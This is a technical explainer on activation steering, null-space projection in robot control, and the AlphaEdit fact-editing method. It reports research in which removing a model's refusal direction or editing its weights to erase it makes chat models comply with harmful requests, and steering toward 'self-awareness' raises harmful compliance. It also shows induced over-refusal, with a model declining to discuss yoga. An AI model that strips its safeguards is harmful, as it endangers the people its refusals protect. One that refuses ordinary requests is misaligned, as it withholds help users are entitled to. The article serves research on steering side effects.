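# Steering a language model's behaviour without damaging its other abilities

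## What activation steering changes and what must stay intact

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms them in stages, and uses the final list to predict what comes next. Steering alters the numbers partway through. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful, less toxic, or more ready to refuse a request. The behaviour they set out to change is called the target behaviour. An early version, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), needed only one pair of contrasting prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate.

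The numbers that steering changes also carry information for everything else the model does. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered about fifty behaviours one at a time in each of three models and found that between 33% and 50% of the behaviour pairs they tested were linked. Several proposed remedies use the linear algebra that lets a robot arm carry out a second task without disturbing its first. Understanding them requires some knowledge of what happens inside a model and a little geometry.

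### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96). Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the vector instead of overwriting it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one of those tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

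Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Here, an activation means the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. It may have a few hundred coordinates in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

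Each layer only adds to the stream, so whatever enters at one layer stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. This is why a single well-placed addition can change a whole answer. Layers can also keep different kinds of information apart by storing them along different directions, where a direction is a fixed mixture of coordinates. However, Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the computing units in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one, so each behaviour is unlikely to have a direction to itself.

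### Adding a vector

The basic intervention is one line:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's own activation, v is the steering vector, and λ is the steering strength, a multiplier that sets how much of v to add. The later layers then compute from the steered activation h′ instead of h. The model's weights, which were set during training, do not change.

Researchers usually find v by taking a difference in means. They collect two sets of examples that contrast in the target behaviour, run both through the model, average each set's activations at a chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other. Suppose activations had only two coordinates. Two requests that the model refuses give (4, 1) and (6, 3), with an average of (5, 2). Two that it answers give (0, 2) and (2, 4), with an average of (1, 3). The difference is v = (4, −1). Adding v at a strength of one half changes an activation of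 (1, 3) to (3, 2.5), which is midway between the two averages.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They computed a candidate vector for every layer and for each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, then used separate examples to pick the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else. When they added this vector during harmless requests, models began refusing those too, which is called over-refusal. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

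*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the common methods for making steering vectors. Contrastive Activation Addition, probably the most widely used, averages over many pairs of prompts. Inference-Time Intervention works on individual attention heads, the parallel units inside the attention part of a layer. Another method uses the direction along which the paired differences vary most. Researchers typically choose which layer to steer by trying several on held-out data, according to *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026).

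None of this ensures that v contains only the target behaviour. An average difference includes anything that separates the two sets of examples, so if the harmful prompts are also longer or ruder, length or rudeness ends up in the vector. Vectors for different aims can also be nearly parallel. *VIAS* (2026) points out that reweighting vectors that lie along one axis can't produce a new direction, so a researcher with two such vectors effectively has only one control.

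### Removing a direction and editing the weights

Sometimes the aim is to take something out. If r is a direction of length one, the amount of r in an activation is the dot product r·h, and removal subtracts exactly that amount:

h′ = h − (r·h)r

Removing the component along r = (1, 0) turns the activations (3, 2) and (−1, 2) both into (0, 2). Adding a vector would shift both activations equally and preserve the difference between them, whereas removal subtracts each activation's own component along r, which erases their difference in that direction. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and token in 13 open chat models, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

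Editing the weights can give the identical result without anyone intervening while the model runs. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W, so one can replace W with W − rrᵀW in every matrix that feeds the residual stream, and the edited model then never produces any r. Other edits are less targeted, such as task arithmetic, which *WAQS* (2026) describes. It subtracts a model's original weights from its weights after further training, then adds or subtracts the difference elsewhere.

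Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, describe steering vectors and weight changes with one formula. A linear step in the model computes Wh + b, where W is the weight matrix, h is the input activation and b is a constant vector. Adding a steering vector amounts to changing b, so every input gets the same shift. Changing W by ΔW shifts the output by ΔW·h, which depends on the input and can be large for one activation and zero for another. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) establishes a general equivalence between weight changes and activation shifts only to first order, so it may not hold when the changes are large.

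### What counts as intact

A steering experiment mainly measures efficacy, which is how far the target behaviour changes as intended, and specificity, which is how far everything else stays the same. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three parts and argue that researchers have studied it far less than efficacy.

Researchers can't measure everything else a model does, so they test a sample. They often measure fluency with perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, assuming that garbled text is hard to predict. They test knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and mathematics with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Some also test behaviour closely related to the one being steered. If the aim is to reduce over-refusal, for example, the obvious check is whether the model still refuses harmful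 requests.

Perplexity is a poor check of fluency. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared it with fluency ratings from a large judge model across 48 combinations of model and method, and found a rank correlation of zero. One steered model repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over, which is bad prose but scores well on perplexity because it is easy to predict. The share of distinct words in each text had a correlation of 0.81 with the ratings. They also argue that MMLU reveals little about how a steered model writes, because it only tests picking an option from a list. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters. The steering that worked on models with only basic training made them less fluent, and steering towards a topic barely worked on versions trained to follow instructions.

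Scores on a broad benchmark can also barely change while behaviour closely related to the target shifts. After Arditi and colleagues removed refusal, MMLU scores in the largest model of each of five families shifted by at most 1.4 points. TruthfulQA scores fell in all five, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Its questions touch on conspiracies and stereotypes, and so border on things a model might refuse to discuss. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found larger changes from vectors with no obvious connection to safety. Steering Alibaba's Qwen 14B towards "self-awareness" raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 4% to 42%. That was their most striking case, and the shifts were mostly below 15 points when they didn't add a jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards).

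Adding a refusal vector to every prompt can make a model much less useful. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried this on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as a baseline. The model resisted every jailbreak in their test, but its average score on four tests of usefulness dropped from 67.1 to 29.1.

### Null spaces, projections and eigenvalues

A matrix is a rule that turns one vector into another. For example, the matrix that keeps the first coordinate and replaces the second with zero turns both (3, 2) and (3, 7) into (3, 0). It turns any vector of the form (0, y) into (0, 0). A matrix's null space is the set of vectors it sends to zero, and adding any of them to an input doesn't change the output.

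In these methods, projection means removing from a vector the part that lies in chosen directions. Setting the first coordinate of the change (1, 1) to zero makes it safe for the rule above and leaves (0, 1). The null space does not have to lie along an axis. For a rule that returns the sum of the two coordinates, it consists of vectors whose entries cancel, such as (1, −1), and the change (1, 0) projects to (½, −½). This keeps half the intended change in the first coordinate, and the second coordinate has to change to keep the sum the same.

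Eigenvalues are useful when the directions have to be found from data. Suppose a researcher wants to protect ordinary prompts and gathers a sample of them, the calibration set, which yields the activations (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1). Stacking these as the columns of a matrix H and multiplying H by its transpose gives HHᵀ, which has 8 and 0.02 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Each eigenvalue of HHᵀ is also the sum of the squared components of the sample's activations along that eigenvector, which is 2² + 2² = 8 for the horizontal direction and 0.1² + (−0.1)² = 0.02 for the vertical.

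An eigenvalue of exactly zero would mean that no prompt in the sample had any activation along the corresponding direction, which is rare in practice. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat a chosen percentage of the eigenvalues, the smallest ones, as zero. The resulting null space is approximate, so some of the intervention can still reach the prompts it should leave alone, which is called leakage.

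### Two guarantees that are easy to confuse

Papers on steering use "null space" for two different kinds of protection. Readout protection uses a change to the activation that does not affect some measurement of it, whatever the prompt. Input protection uses an intervention that does nothing when the activation comes from a protected prompt.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference between readout protection and input protection. Suppose the intended change is (1, 1) and the protected measurement is the first coordinate. Readout protection projects the change to (0, 1) and adds it to every activation. Input protection computes the change by multiplying each activation h by a matrix Δ, chosen so that Δh = 0 for protected activations. If ordinary prompts give (2, 0) and harmful ones give (2, 1), a suitable Δ maps (x, y) to (y, y), so the change is (0, 0) for ordinary prompts and (1,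 1) for harmful ones.

| Activation before steering | After adding (0, 1) | After adding Δh |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt: (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Harmful prompt: (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |

Readout protection keeps the first coordinate at 2 in both rows, but the ordinary prompt now has the activation that a harmful prompt had before steering. Any later layer that depends on the second coordinate will therefore respond as it did to the harmful prompt. Input protection leaves the ordinary prompt's activation unchanged, so everything downstream of it is unchanged too. The harmful prompt's activation gets the full change, including the change to its first coordinate.

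*OrthoEraser* (2026), a method for erasing concepts from a model, is an example of readout protection. It replaces the unwanted direction d with (I − P)d, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the protected directions. Subtracting the result from the activation leaves the activation's protected part unchanged. This guarantee is exact, but it covers only the chosen readout at the chosen layer. Li and colleagues found this limit when they projected the refusal direction out of their steering vectors. The disturbance to safety shrank by an average of 11 to 25%, depending on the model, but it should have vanished if refusal depended on that readout alone. They suggest that refusal occupies more than one direction, and that later layers can rebuild the removed component.

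Input protection fails in other ways. It covers only activations that resemble the calibration set, and leakage grows with steering strength. In the example, an ordinary prompt at (2, 0.1) receives a change of (0.1, 0.1), but at a strength of ten this becomes (1, 1), the whole intervention. Sheng and colleagues' AlphaSteer has this form, and it guarantees only approximately zero change for harmless prompts (Δh ≈ 0).

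Even careful work can confuse the two ideas. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different steering vectors have the same effect, because one can add to v any direction that the model's output does not respond to. Such directions form a null space of the readout. But the paper estimates the size of this space from how activations vary across prompts, which is a fact about inputs. Steering along a direction that ordinary activations never use may still have a strong effect on the output.

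### Which direction, when, and how much

Steering methods that try to limit side effects differ mainly in three choices, one of which is the direction of the change. Projection addresses this choice by removing part of the steering vector. In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), a projection meant to protect the model's attention kept over 95% of the original efficacy, because the part it removed made up only a small fraction of the vector's length. A projection could remove most of the vector if what it protects lies close to what the vector steers.

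A gate is a rule that decides, for each prompt or token, whether to steer. If it steers too often, the side effects return. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares several methods on Llama-3.3-70B. One honesty method lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points because neutral tokens fell on the wrong side of its boundary and were corrected unnecessarily. Another scored within about 3 points of the unsteered model.

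How much to steer is the hardest of the three to settle in advance. Xu and colleagues found that a model's leaning towards the target concept rises roughly in proportion to steering strength at first, then levels off. Its ability to give a coherent, relevant answer is best near zero strength and declines as strength increases. They attribute this to strong steering pushing activations out of the limited region they naturally occupy. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that the vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering at the natural scale did almost nothing.

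Some methods therefore limit the steered activation. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) rescales each steered activation to its original length and caps how far it may lie along v, which clearly helped in its tests. But rescaling can also shrink coordinates that the steering vector didn't change. For example, adding (12, 0) to an activation of (0, 5) gives (12, 5), which has length 13. Rescaling this to length 5 gives roughly (4.6, 1.9), so the second coordinate loses more than half its value.

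## A robot arm that runs a second task without disturbing the first

A person can hold a full cup still while moving their elbow, because the human arm has more joints than are needed to place the hand. Some combinations of joint movements cancel out at the hand and change only the arm's posture. Robot arms with spare joints can do this too, and engineers use it to keep the elbow clear of obstacles, or the joints away from the ends of their range, while the hand continues its task. This technique, called null-space control, is a form of readout protection in which the protected measurement is the hand's movement.

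A group at Kyoto University developed the idea in the 1980s. Hanafusa, Yoshikawa and Nakamura (1983) studied arms with spare joints in *Redundancy Analysis of Articulated Robot Arms and Its Utilization for Tasks*. *Task-Priority Based Redundancy Control of Robot Manipulators* (Nakamura, Hanafusa and Yoshikawa, 1987) presented the general scheme, known as task-priority control, in English. An engineer divides a job into subtasks and ranks them, and each subtask may use only the freedom of movement that the higher-ranked ones leave.

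### From joint speeds to hand speed

Let q be the list of joint angles and x the position of the hand. A dot means a rate of change, so q̇ lists the joint speeds and ẋ is the hand's velocity. At any given pose the two have a linear relationship:

ẋ = Jq̇

The matrix J, called the Jacobian, has one column per joint. Each column gives the hand's velocity when that joint alone turns at one radian (about 57 degrees) per second.

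Take an arm that moves on a flat surface and has three links, each of length one. Its joints are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and its hand is at (1, 2). A turning joint moves the hand at right angles to the line between them, at a speed equal to their distance. The joint at (1, 0) is two units directly below the hand, so turning it anticlockwise moves the hand left at speed 2, which gives the column (−2, 0). The joint at (1, 1) gives (−1, 0), and the one at (0, 0) gives (−2, 1). Side by side, the columns form

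J = [[−2, −2, −1], [1, 0, 0]]

where the first row gives the hand's horizontal velocity and the second its vertical velocity.

The null space of J contains the joint speeds that leave the hand still. Only the first joint can move the hand vertically in this pose, so it must not turn. The horizontal effects of the other two cancel if the third joint turns twice as fast as the second, in the opposite direction. The null space therefore consists of all multiples of (0, 1, −2).

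An arm is redundant only relative to a task, as De Luca explains in the lecture slides *Robots with kinematic redundancy*. This arm has three joints, and its task is to place the hand at a point, which two numbers specify, so one joint is spare. If the hand also had to face a particular way, the task would involve three numbers and need all three joints.

### Adding the second movement

Because of the spare joint, many different joint speeds produce the same hand velocity. The pseudoinverse of J, written J⁺, picks the smallest of them, meaning the one with the lowest sum of squares. When the rows of J are independent, J⁺ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹, which for this arm is

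J⁺ = [[0, 1], [−0.4, −0.8], [−0.2, −0.4]]

To move the hand right at one unit per second, the controller multiplies J⁺ by (1, 0) and gets joint speeds of (0, −0.4, −0.2).

Now suppose there is also a second movement, q̇₀, which might turn the joints towards a preferred posture. The full command is

q̇ = J⁺ẋ₁ + (I − J⁺J)q̇₀

where ẋ₁ is the hand velocity that the main task requires and I, as before, leaves every vector unchanged. Methods for editing facts in language models later borrowed the projection in the second term.

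Rocco's course slides, *Control of industrial robots*, multiply the second term by J to show that it does not affect the hand's velocity. Since JJ⁺ = I, the product J(I − J⁺J) equals J − J, or zero, so the hand's velocity is ẋ₁ whatever q̇₀ is. Jia's *Tutorial on Robotic Manipulator Control* presents this form of the command as the general solution, so every set of joint speeds that achieves ẋ₁ can be written this way for some q̇₀.

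For this arm, the projector I − J⁺J keeps only the part of q̇₀ that lies along (0, 1, −2). If q̇₀ is (1, 1, 0), using it without projection would add (−4, 1) to the hand's velocity. Projection changes it to (0, 0.2, −0.4), which adds nothing to the hand's velocity. Combined with the main command, it gives joint speeds of (0, −0.2, −0.6), and the hand still moves right at one unit per second.

The projection shortens the second movement by more than two thirds. The first joint no longer turns, and the third joint now turns although q̇₀ left it still. If q̇₀ had been (1, 0, 0), the projected movement would have been zero. The projector keeps the second task from disturbing the hand, but it doesn't guarantee how much of that task gets done.

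### Why the guarantee is only local

The Jacobian describes one pose and changes as the arm moves. Suppose the arm starts in the pose above and takes a large step along the null direction, turning its joints by (0, 0.5, −1) radians. The second and third links then lean half a radian in opposite directions from vertical. Their sideways displacements cancel, as J predicts, but both links lose height, so the hand ends up at (1, 1.755), almost a quarter of a unit too low.

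With a step a tenth as large, (0, 0.05, −0.1), the hand ends up at (1, 1.9975), about a hundredth of the previous error. The error grows with the square of the step, so many small steps produce far less error than one large one, provided that the controller recomputes J after each step. After the first small step, the null direction changes from (0, 1, −2) to roughly (0.1, 0.9, −2), because the first joint must lift the arm slightly to offset the height lost as the elbow bends. Ten such steps, with J recomputed each time, turn the third joint through the same full radian and leave the hand only about 0.025 units out of place. If the controller kept to the original direction, the ten steps would end exactly where the single large step did.

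Robots therefore repeat the calculation continually. The arms in *Energy-Aware Hierarchical Control of Joint Velocities* (Wittmann, Hornung and colleagues, 2023) need a new command a thousand times a second, so each calculation has to finish within a millisecond. The paper's formula took less than that on average for four ranked tasks. An earlier method it cites, which solved an optimisation problem in every cycle, averaged 3.7 milliseconds for three tasks.

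Small errors still add up, so the controller also measures where the hand is. De Luca replaces the desired velocity ẋ₁ with ẋ₁ + K(x₁ − x), where x₁ is the hand's intended position, x is its measured position, and K sets how strongly the controller corrects the difference. If the hand is 0.0025 units too low and K is 10 per second, the controller adds an upward velocity of 0.025 units per second. This corrects for errors from disturbances, a wrong starting position, and treating a curved path as straight. Some steering methods for language models also use feedback.

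However, feedback on the hand doesn't control the rest of the arm. Albu-Schäffer and Sachtler (2023), in *Redundancy Resolution at Position Level*, point out that when the hand follows a path back to its starting point, the joints generally don't return to their starting angles. The final posture depends on the route, so an engineer who specifies every task in full still can't work out where the elbow will be without knowing where it was before. They instead look for a second task that is compatible with the main one across many poses, which would make projection unnecessary. Such a task doesn't always exist, and when it doesn't, they train a neural network to find the nearest approximation. They tested this on a robot with seven joints.

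### Ranking three or more tasks

*An Overview of Null Space Projections for Redundant, Torque Controlled Robots* (Dietrich, Ott and Albu-Schäffer, 2015) compares two common ways to protect the higher-ranked tasks when an arm has three tasks. Successive projection applies a separate projector for each higher-ranked task, one after another. Augmented projection stacks the Jacobians of those tasks into one matrix and projects onto the null space of the whole stack.

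In the same three-joint arm, suppose task 1 is to control the direction of the first link, which depends only on the first joint, so its Jacobian is (1, 0, 0). Task 2 is to control the direction of the second link, which depends on the first two joints, so its Jacobian is (1, 1, 0). Task 3 calls for joint speeds of (0, 2, 1), but it should not turn either of these links.

| Projection applied to task 3 | Joint speeds that remain | Turning speed of link 1 | Turning speed of link 2 |
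|---|---|---|---|
| Successive: task 1, then task 2 | (−1, 1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| Successive: task 2, then task 1 | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Augmented: both together | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, projecting for task 1 changes nothing, because (0, 2, 1) doesn't involve the first joint. Projecting for task 2 then subtracts (1, 1, 0), which sets the first joint turning. The lowest-ranked task therefore disturbs the highest-ranked one, even though the controller projected for both tasks 1 and 2. Reversing the order protects task 1 but disturbs task 2. Augmented projection keeps only the third joint's movement, which affects neither link.

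Descriptions of successive projection differ on which task can be disturbed because they multiply the projectors in different orders. Wittmann and colleagues warn that a third task may disturb the first, as in the top row. In *Task Hierarchical Control via Null-Space Projection and Path Integral Approach*, Patil, Funada and colleagues (2025) use the order in the middle row. They write that lower-priority tasks do not interfere with higher ones, but with their formula this is generally true only for the top task. Successive and augmented projection give the same result when the Jacobians of the higher tasks are at right angles to each other, unlike (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0).

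Stacking Jacobians becomes expensive as tasks accumulate. Siciliano and Slotine (1991), in *A general framework for managing multiple tasks in highly redundant robotic systems*, worked out a way to add one task at a time, and tried it on a snake-like robot. With Nₖ₋₁ as the projector for the whole stack of tasks above task k, the step is

q̇ₖ = q̇ₖ₋₁ + (JₖNₖ₋₁)⁺(ẋₖ − Jₖq̇ₖ₋₁)

The last bracket is the part of task k that the movements for the higher-priority tasks don't happen to achieve. The pseudoinverse in front of it gives the smallest movement that supplies this missing part using only the degrees of freedom those tasks leave available.

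The recursive formula can achieve more than projecting a finished movement. Suppose task 1 requires the first link to stay still and task 2 requires the second link to turn at one radian per second. Task 2 alone would split the speed equally between the first two joints, giving (0.5, 0.5, 0). Projecting that movement for task 1 removes the first joint's share and leaves (0, 0.5, 0), so the second link turns at half the required speed. The recursive formula reassigns that share to the second joint, giving (0, 1, 0), which satisfies both tasks.

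### Forces instead of speeds

So far, the controller has commanded joint speeds. Many arms take torque (turning force) commands instead, which makes them gentler when they touch something. A force F at the hand then corresponds to joint torques τ = JᵀF, and the projector becomes I − JᵀGᵀ, where G is some inverse of J. The choice of G now matters, because the same torque accelerates a light link more than a heavy one.

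A static projector uses the ordinary pseudoinverse, G = J⁺, and ignores mass. A dynamically consistent projector accounts for mass so that the second task produces no acceleration in the first. It uses G = M⁻¹Jᵀ(JM⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹, where M is the inertia matrix, which relates the joints' accelerations to the torques needed to produce them. This projector comes from Khatib's operational space formulation, which describes an arm's motion and forces at the hand.

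Two motorised carts on a rail illustrate the difference. One weighs 1 kg and the other 4 kg. The main task is to keep the gap between them constant, and the second task is to push the light cart with a force of 5 newtons. The static projector turns this into 2.5 newtons on each cart. The light cart then accelerates at 2.5 m/s² and the heavy one at 0.625 m/s², so the gap changes. The dynamically consistent projector instead assigns 1 newton to the light cart and 4 newtons to the heavy one. Both accelerate at 1 m/s², so the gap stays the same.

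Dietrich and colleagues show that infinitely many weightings, including the inertia matrix, give dynamic consistency. They also analyse a projector that uses the stiffness of the joints instead of their inertia. When Wittmann and colleagues simulated a four-joint arm driven by speed commands, the second task caused no acceleration in the first under either weighting. With torque commands, only the inertia weighting achieved this.

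The dynamically consistent projector is calculated from the masses, so it requires accurate values for them. If the heavy cart actually weighs 5 kg, forces of 1 and 4 newtons accelerate the carts at 1 and 0.8 m/s², and the gap changes again, though less than with the static projector. San José Pro, Hausdörfer and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, offer both projectors in their robot-control software and say that the dynamic one tracks the main task better if the model of the robot is accurate enough. Nakanishi, Cory and colleagues (2008), in *Operational space control*, concluded from extensive experiments that, because models always contain errors, one of the simplified methods, based on accelerations, can perform better, be easier to tune and be more robust.

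A test of CRISP on a real Franka arm gives some idea of the size of the errors, although it compared controllers for the main task and not projectors. The controller that uses the inertia model settled 5.54 mm from a fixed target. A simpler one, which acts like a spring between the hand and the target, settled 4.73 mm away, and clipping its tracking error reduced this to 0.81 mm. San José Pro and colleagues caution that such figures depend on the settings, so the test doesn't establish that the simpler controller is better, but it does suggest that tuning can matter more than a theoretically better use of the inertia model.

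### Conditions for non-interference

A robot arm can run a second task without disturbing the first only if it has spare degrees of freedom, an accurate model, a pose in which J has full rank, an order of priority for the tasks, and steps small enough for J to remain a good approximation. Its motors must also be able to carry out the projected command.

If a robot has n joints and its first two tasks take m₁ and m₂ numbers to specify, n − m₁ − m₂ directions of motion remain free for other tasks, as long as the first two don't conflict. Patil and colleagues note that once no directions remain, adding tasks is useless because projection removes them entirely. The arm in the example has one direction left after placing its hand, so it can take on one more one-dimensional task.

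An inaccurate model causes a different kind of error from a large step. Suppose the arm's third link is really 1.1 units long. The controller still computes (0, 0.2, −0.4) as a harmless movement, but the hand drifts sideways at 0.02 units per second. Smaller steps don't reduce this error, because it is proportional to the distance the joints travel and not to its square. Correcting it requires a better model or feedback from the hand.

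A singularity is a pose in which J loses rank, so the hand can't move in some direction. The example arm is in one when it is stretched out straight along the horizontal axis. Turning any joint then moves the hand only vertically, J becomes [[0, 0, 0], [3, 2, 1]], and JJᵀ has no inverse. Close to such a pose, moving the hand along the arm requires very high joint speeds. Khatib temporarily drops the blocked direction from the hand's task and treats the arm as having an extra spare joint for the remaining directions.

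Two tasks can also conflict even when the arm's pose would allow either one alone, which De Luca calls an algorithmic singularity. Suppose the Jacobian of task 1 is (1, 0, 0) and that of task 2 is (1, 0.01, 0). Once the first joint is reserved for task 1, the second has to turn at 100 radians per second to achieve a rate of 1 in task 2. De Luca recommends damped least squares here, a modified pseudoinverse that accepts some error in exchange for lower speeds. With a damping constant of 0.1, the second joint turns at about 1 radian per second and task 2 reaches only about 1% of its required rate, but task 1 is not disturbed.

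A joint's speed limit can make the hand move even when the projection is correct. If the third joint can't exceed 0.3 radians per second, the harmless movement (0, 0.2, −0.4) becomes (0, 0.2, −0.3), and the hand moves left at 0.1 units per second. Scaling the whole movement down to (0, 0.15, −0.3) would keep the hand still. De Luca's slides describe a more elaborate remedy that holds the most overloaded joint at its speed limit, uses the remaining joints to compensate, and slows the main task only if they can't.

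The engineer has to choose the order of priority, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. This order doesn't have to stay fixed. Wittmann and colleagues give each task an importance between 0 and 1 that changes as the robot moves, so that avoiding an obstacle moves up the ranking as the obstacle gets closer. They blend the old and new rankings so that the commands don't change abruptly.

Even when all these conditions hold, the second task can fail because the robot's movement is calculated one step at a time. *Towards Task-Prioritized Policy Composition* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot whose first priority is to avoid a U-shaped obstacle and whose second is to reach a goal on the far side. The robot drives into the U and stops there, because the projection permits movement towards the goal until the obstacle blocks it. Driving around the obstacle would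 satisfy both tasks, but the robot would first have to move away from the goal.

Albu-Schäffer and Sachtler describe a more dangerous failure in torque-controlled arms. If the second task acts like a spring pulling the arm towards a preferred posture, projection can cancel the spring's entire force while leaving the spring stretched. A slight change of pose may then release it, causing large forces and high speeds. They still think projection deserves to be the standard method, because it accepts almost any additional task. For robots with many spare joints, however, they note that its benefit levels off and that adding the controllers together may be worth considering.

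## AlphaEdit: editing facts while preserving other knowledge

Steering changes a model's activations each time it runs, while model editing changes its weights once, usually to correct or update a fact such as who holds an office. Both can cause side effects, because the weights that hold one fact also help produce many others. AlphaEdit, a method from 2024, limits these side effects with the same projection that robot controllers use.

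### Facts as keys and values

In simplified form, the feed-forward part of a layer uses two matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns a token's activation into a longer vector k, which has 14,336 coordinates in Llama3-8B. The second matrix, W, turns k into v = Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

Researchers who edit models call k a key and v a value. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", the key represents the tower and the value supplies information that points to Paris. On this reading, W stores facts, and multiplying it by a key retrieves one. But all the facts share the same numbers in W, so changing W to give one key a new value generally changes the values of other keys too.

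### Changing a fact by least squares

ROME, from 2022, edits one fact at a time, and its successor MEMIT can edit thousands. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps that such methods share. They first find the layers that matter for a fact by adding noise to the model's activations, then gradually restoring them to see where the original answer returns. Next, they search for a value that makes the model give the new answer. Finally, they change W so that the fact's key produces this value.

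Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the facts to change, let V₁ hold their new values, and let Δ be the change to W. The edit succeeds if (W + Δ)K₁ = V₁. To limit the damage, the editor also needs K₀, the keys of the knowledge to preserve. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so researchers estimate K₀ from text, typically 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. MEMIT then looks for the Δ that minimises

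‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the disturbance to the preserved ones. The solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where R = V₁ − WK₁ is the difference between the new values and the current ones.

Suppose keys have two coordinates, values are single numbers, and W = (1, 0). A preserved fact has the key (2, 0) and therefore the value 2. The fact to edit has the key (2, 1), which also gives 2, and its new value should be 7. The smallest change to W that achieves this is (2, 1), but it also raises the preserved fact's value from 2 to 6. With the second term included, the solution is to change W by (0, 5), which gives the edited fact its new value and leaves the preserved one at 2.

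This works neatly because the preserved key leaves a direction free. In Llama3-8B, K₀ has 100,000 columns but only 14,336 rows, so the preserved keys usually leave no direction completely free, and MEMIT must trade one error off against the other.

### Restricting the edit to a null space

AlphaEdit replaces the penalty on ΔK₀ with a hard restriction. Fang and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and keep those whose eigenvalues are zero. With these as the columns of a matrix Û, the projector is P = ÛÛᵀ, which satisfies PK₀ = 0. The method allows only changes of the form ΔP, and so

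(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

whatever Δ is. In the example, P sets the first coordinate to zero, which restricts the change to the form (0, δ), and the best choice is again (0, 5).

This is the robot's projector I − J⁺J with K₀ᵀ in place of J. Here, however, it provides input protection, because it ensures that the change to W doesn't affect W's output for the preserved keys. In AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues later applied the same projector to activations.

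The full method minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

where Kₚ holds the keys of facts from earlier rounds of editing. The second term keeps the change small and the third protects the earlier edits. The solution resembles MEMIT's:

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

P depends only on K₀, so Fang and colleagues compute it once and reuse it for every edit.

The projection protects other knowledge but doesn't guarantee that the edit itself succeeds, as with the robot's second task. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the share of the intended change that a single edit achieves. This share is kᵀPk / (kᵀPk + μ), where k is the edited fact's key and μ is the weight on the size penalty. In the example, kᵀPk is 1, so the edit achieves half the intended change if μ is 1 and 99% if μ is 0.01. If a key lay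 entirely in protected directions, kᵀPk would be zero and AlphaEdit couldn't edit that fact at all.

### The original results and a reproduction

The main test is CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements, such as that Lower Assam, a region of India, is in Romania. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Generalisation is the same measure for paraphrased prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about related subjects for which the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one. Each score compares two answers, so a model with no preference would get about 50%.

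In June 2026, Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments with the released code. Both teams made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The results for Llama3-8B, in per cent, were:

| | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.8 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| MEMIT, original study | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit, original study | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
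| AlphaEdit, reproduction | 99.3 | 93.4 | 69.0 |

The evidence therefore supports the efficacy figure of 99%. AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT was much smaller on GPT-J, an older model. On that model, Fang and colleagues reported an efficacy of 99.8% for AlphaEdit and 98.6% for MEMIT, and a specificity of 75.5% for AlphaEdit and 63.6% for MEMIT.

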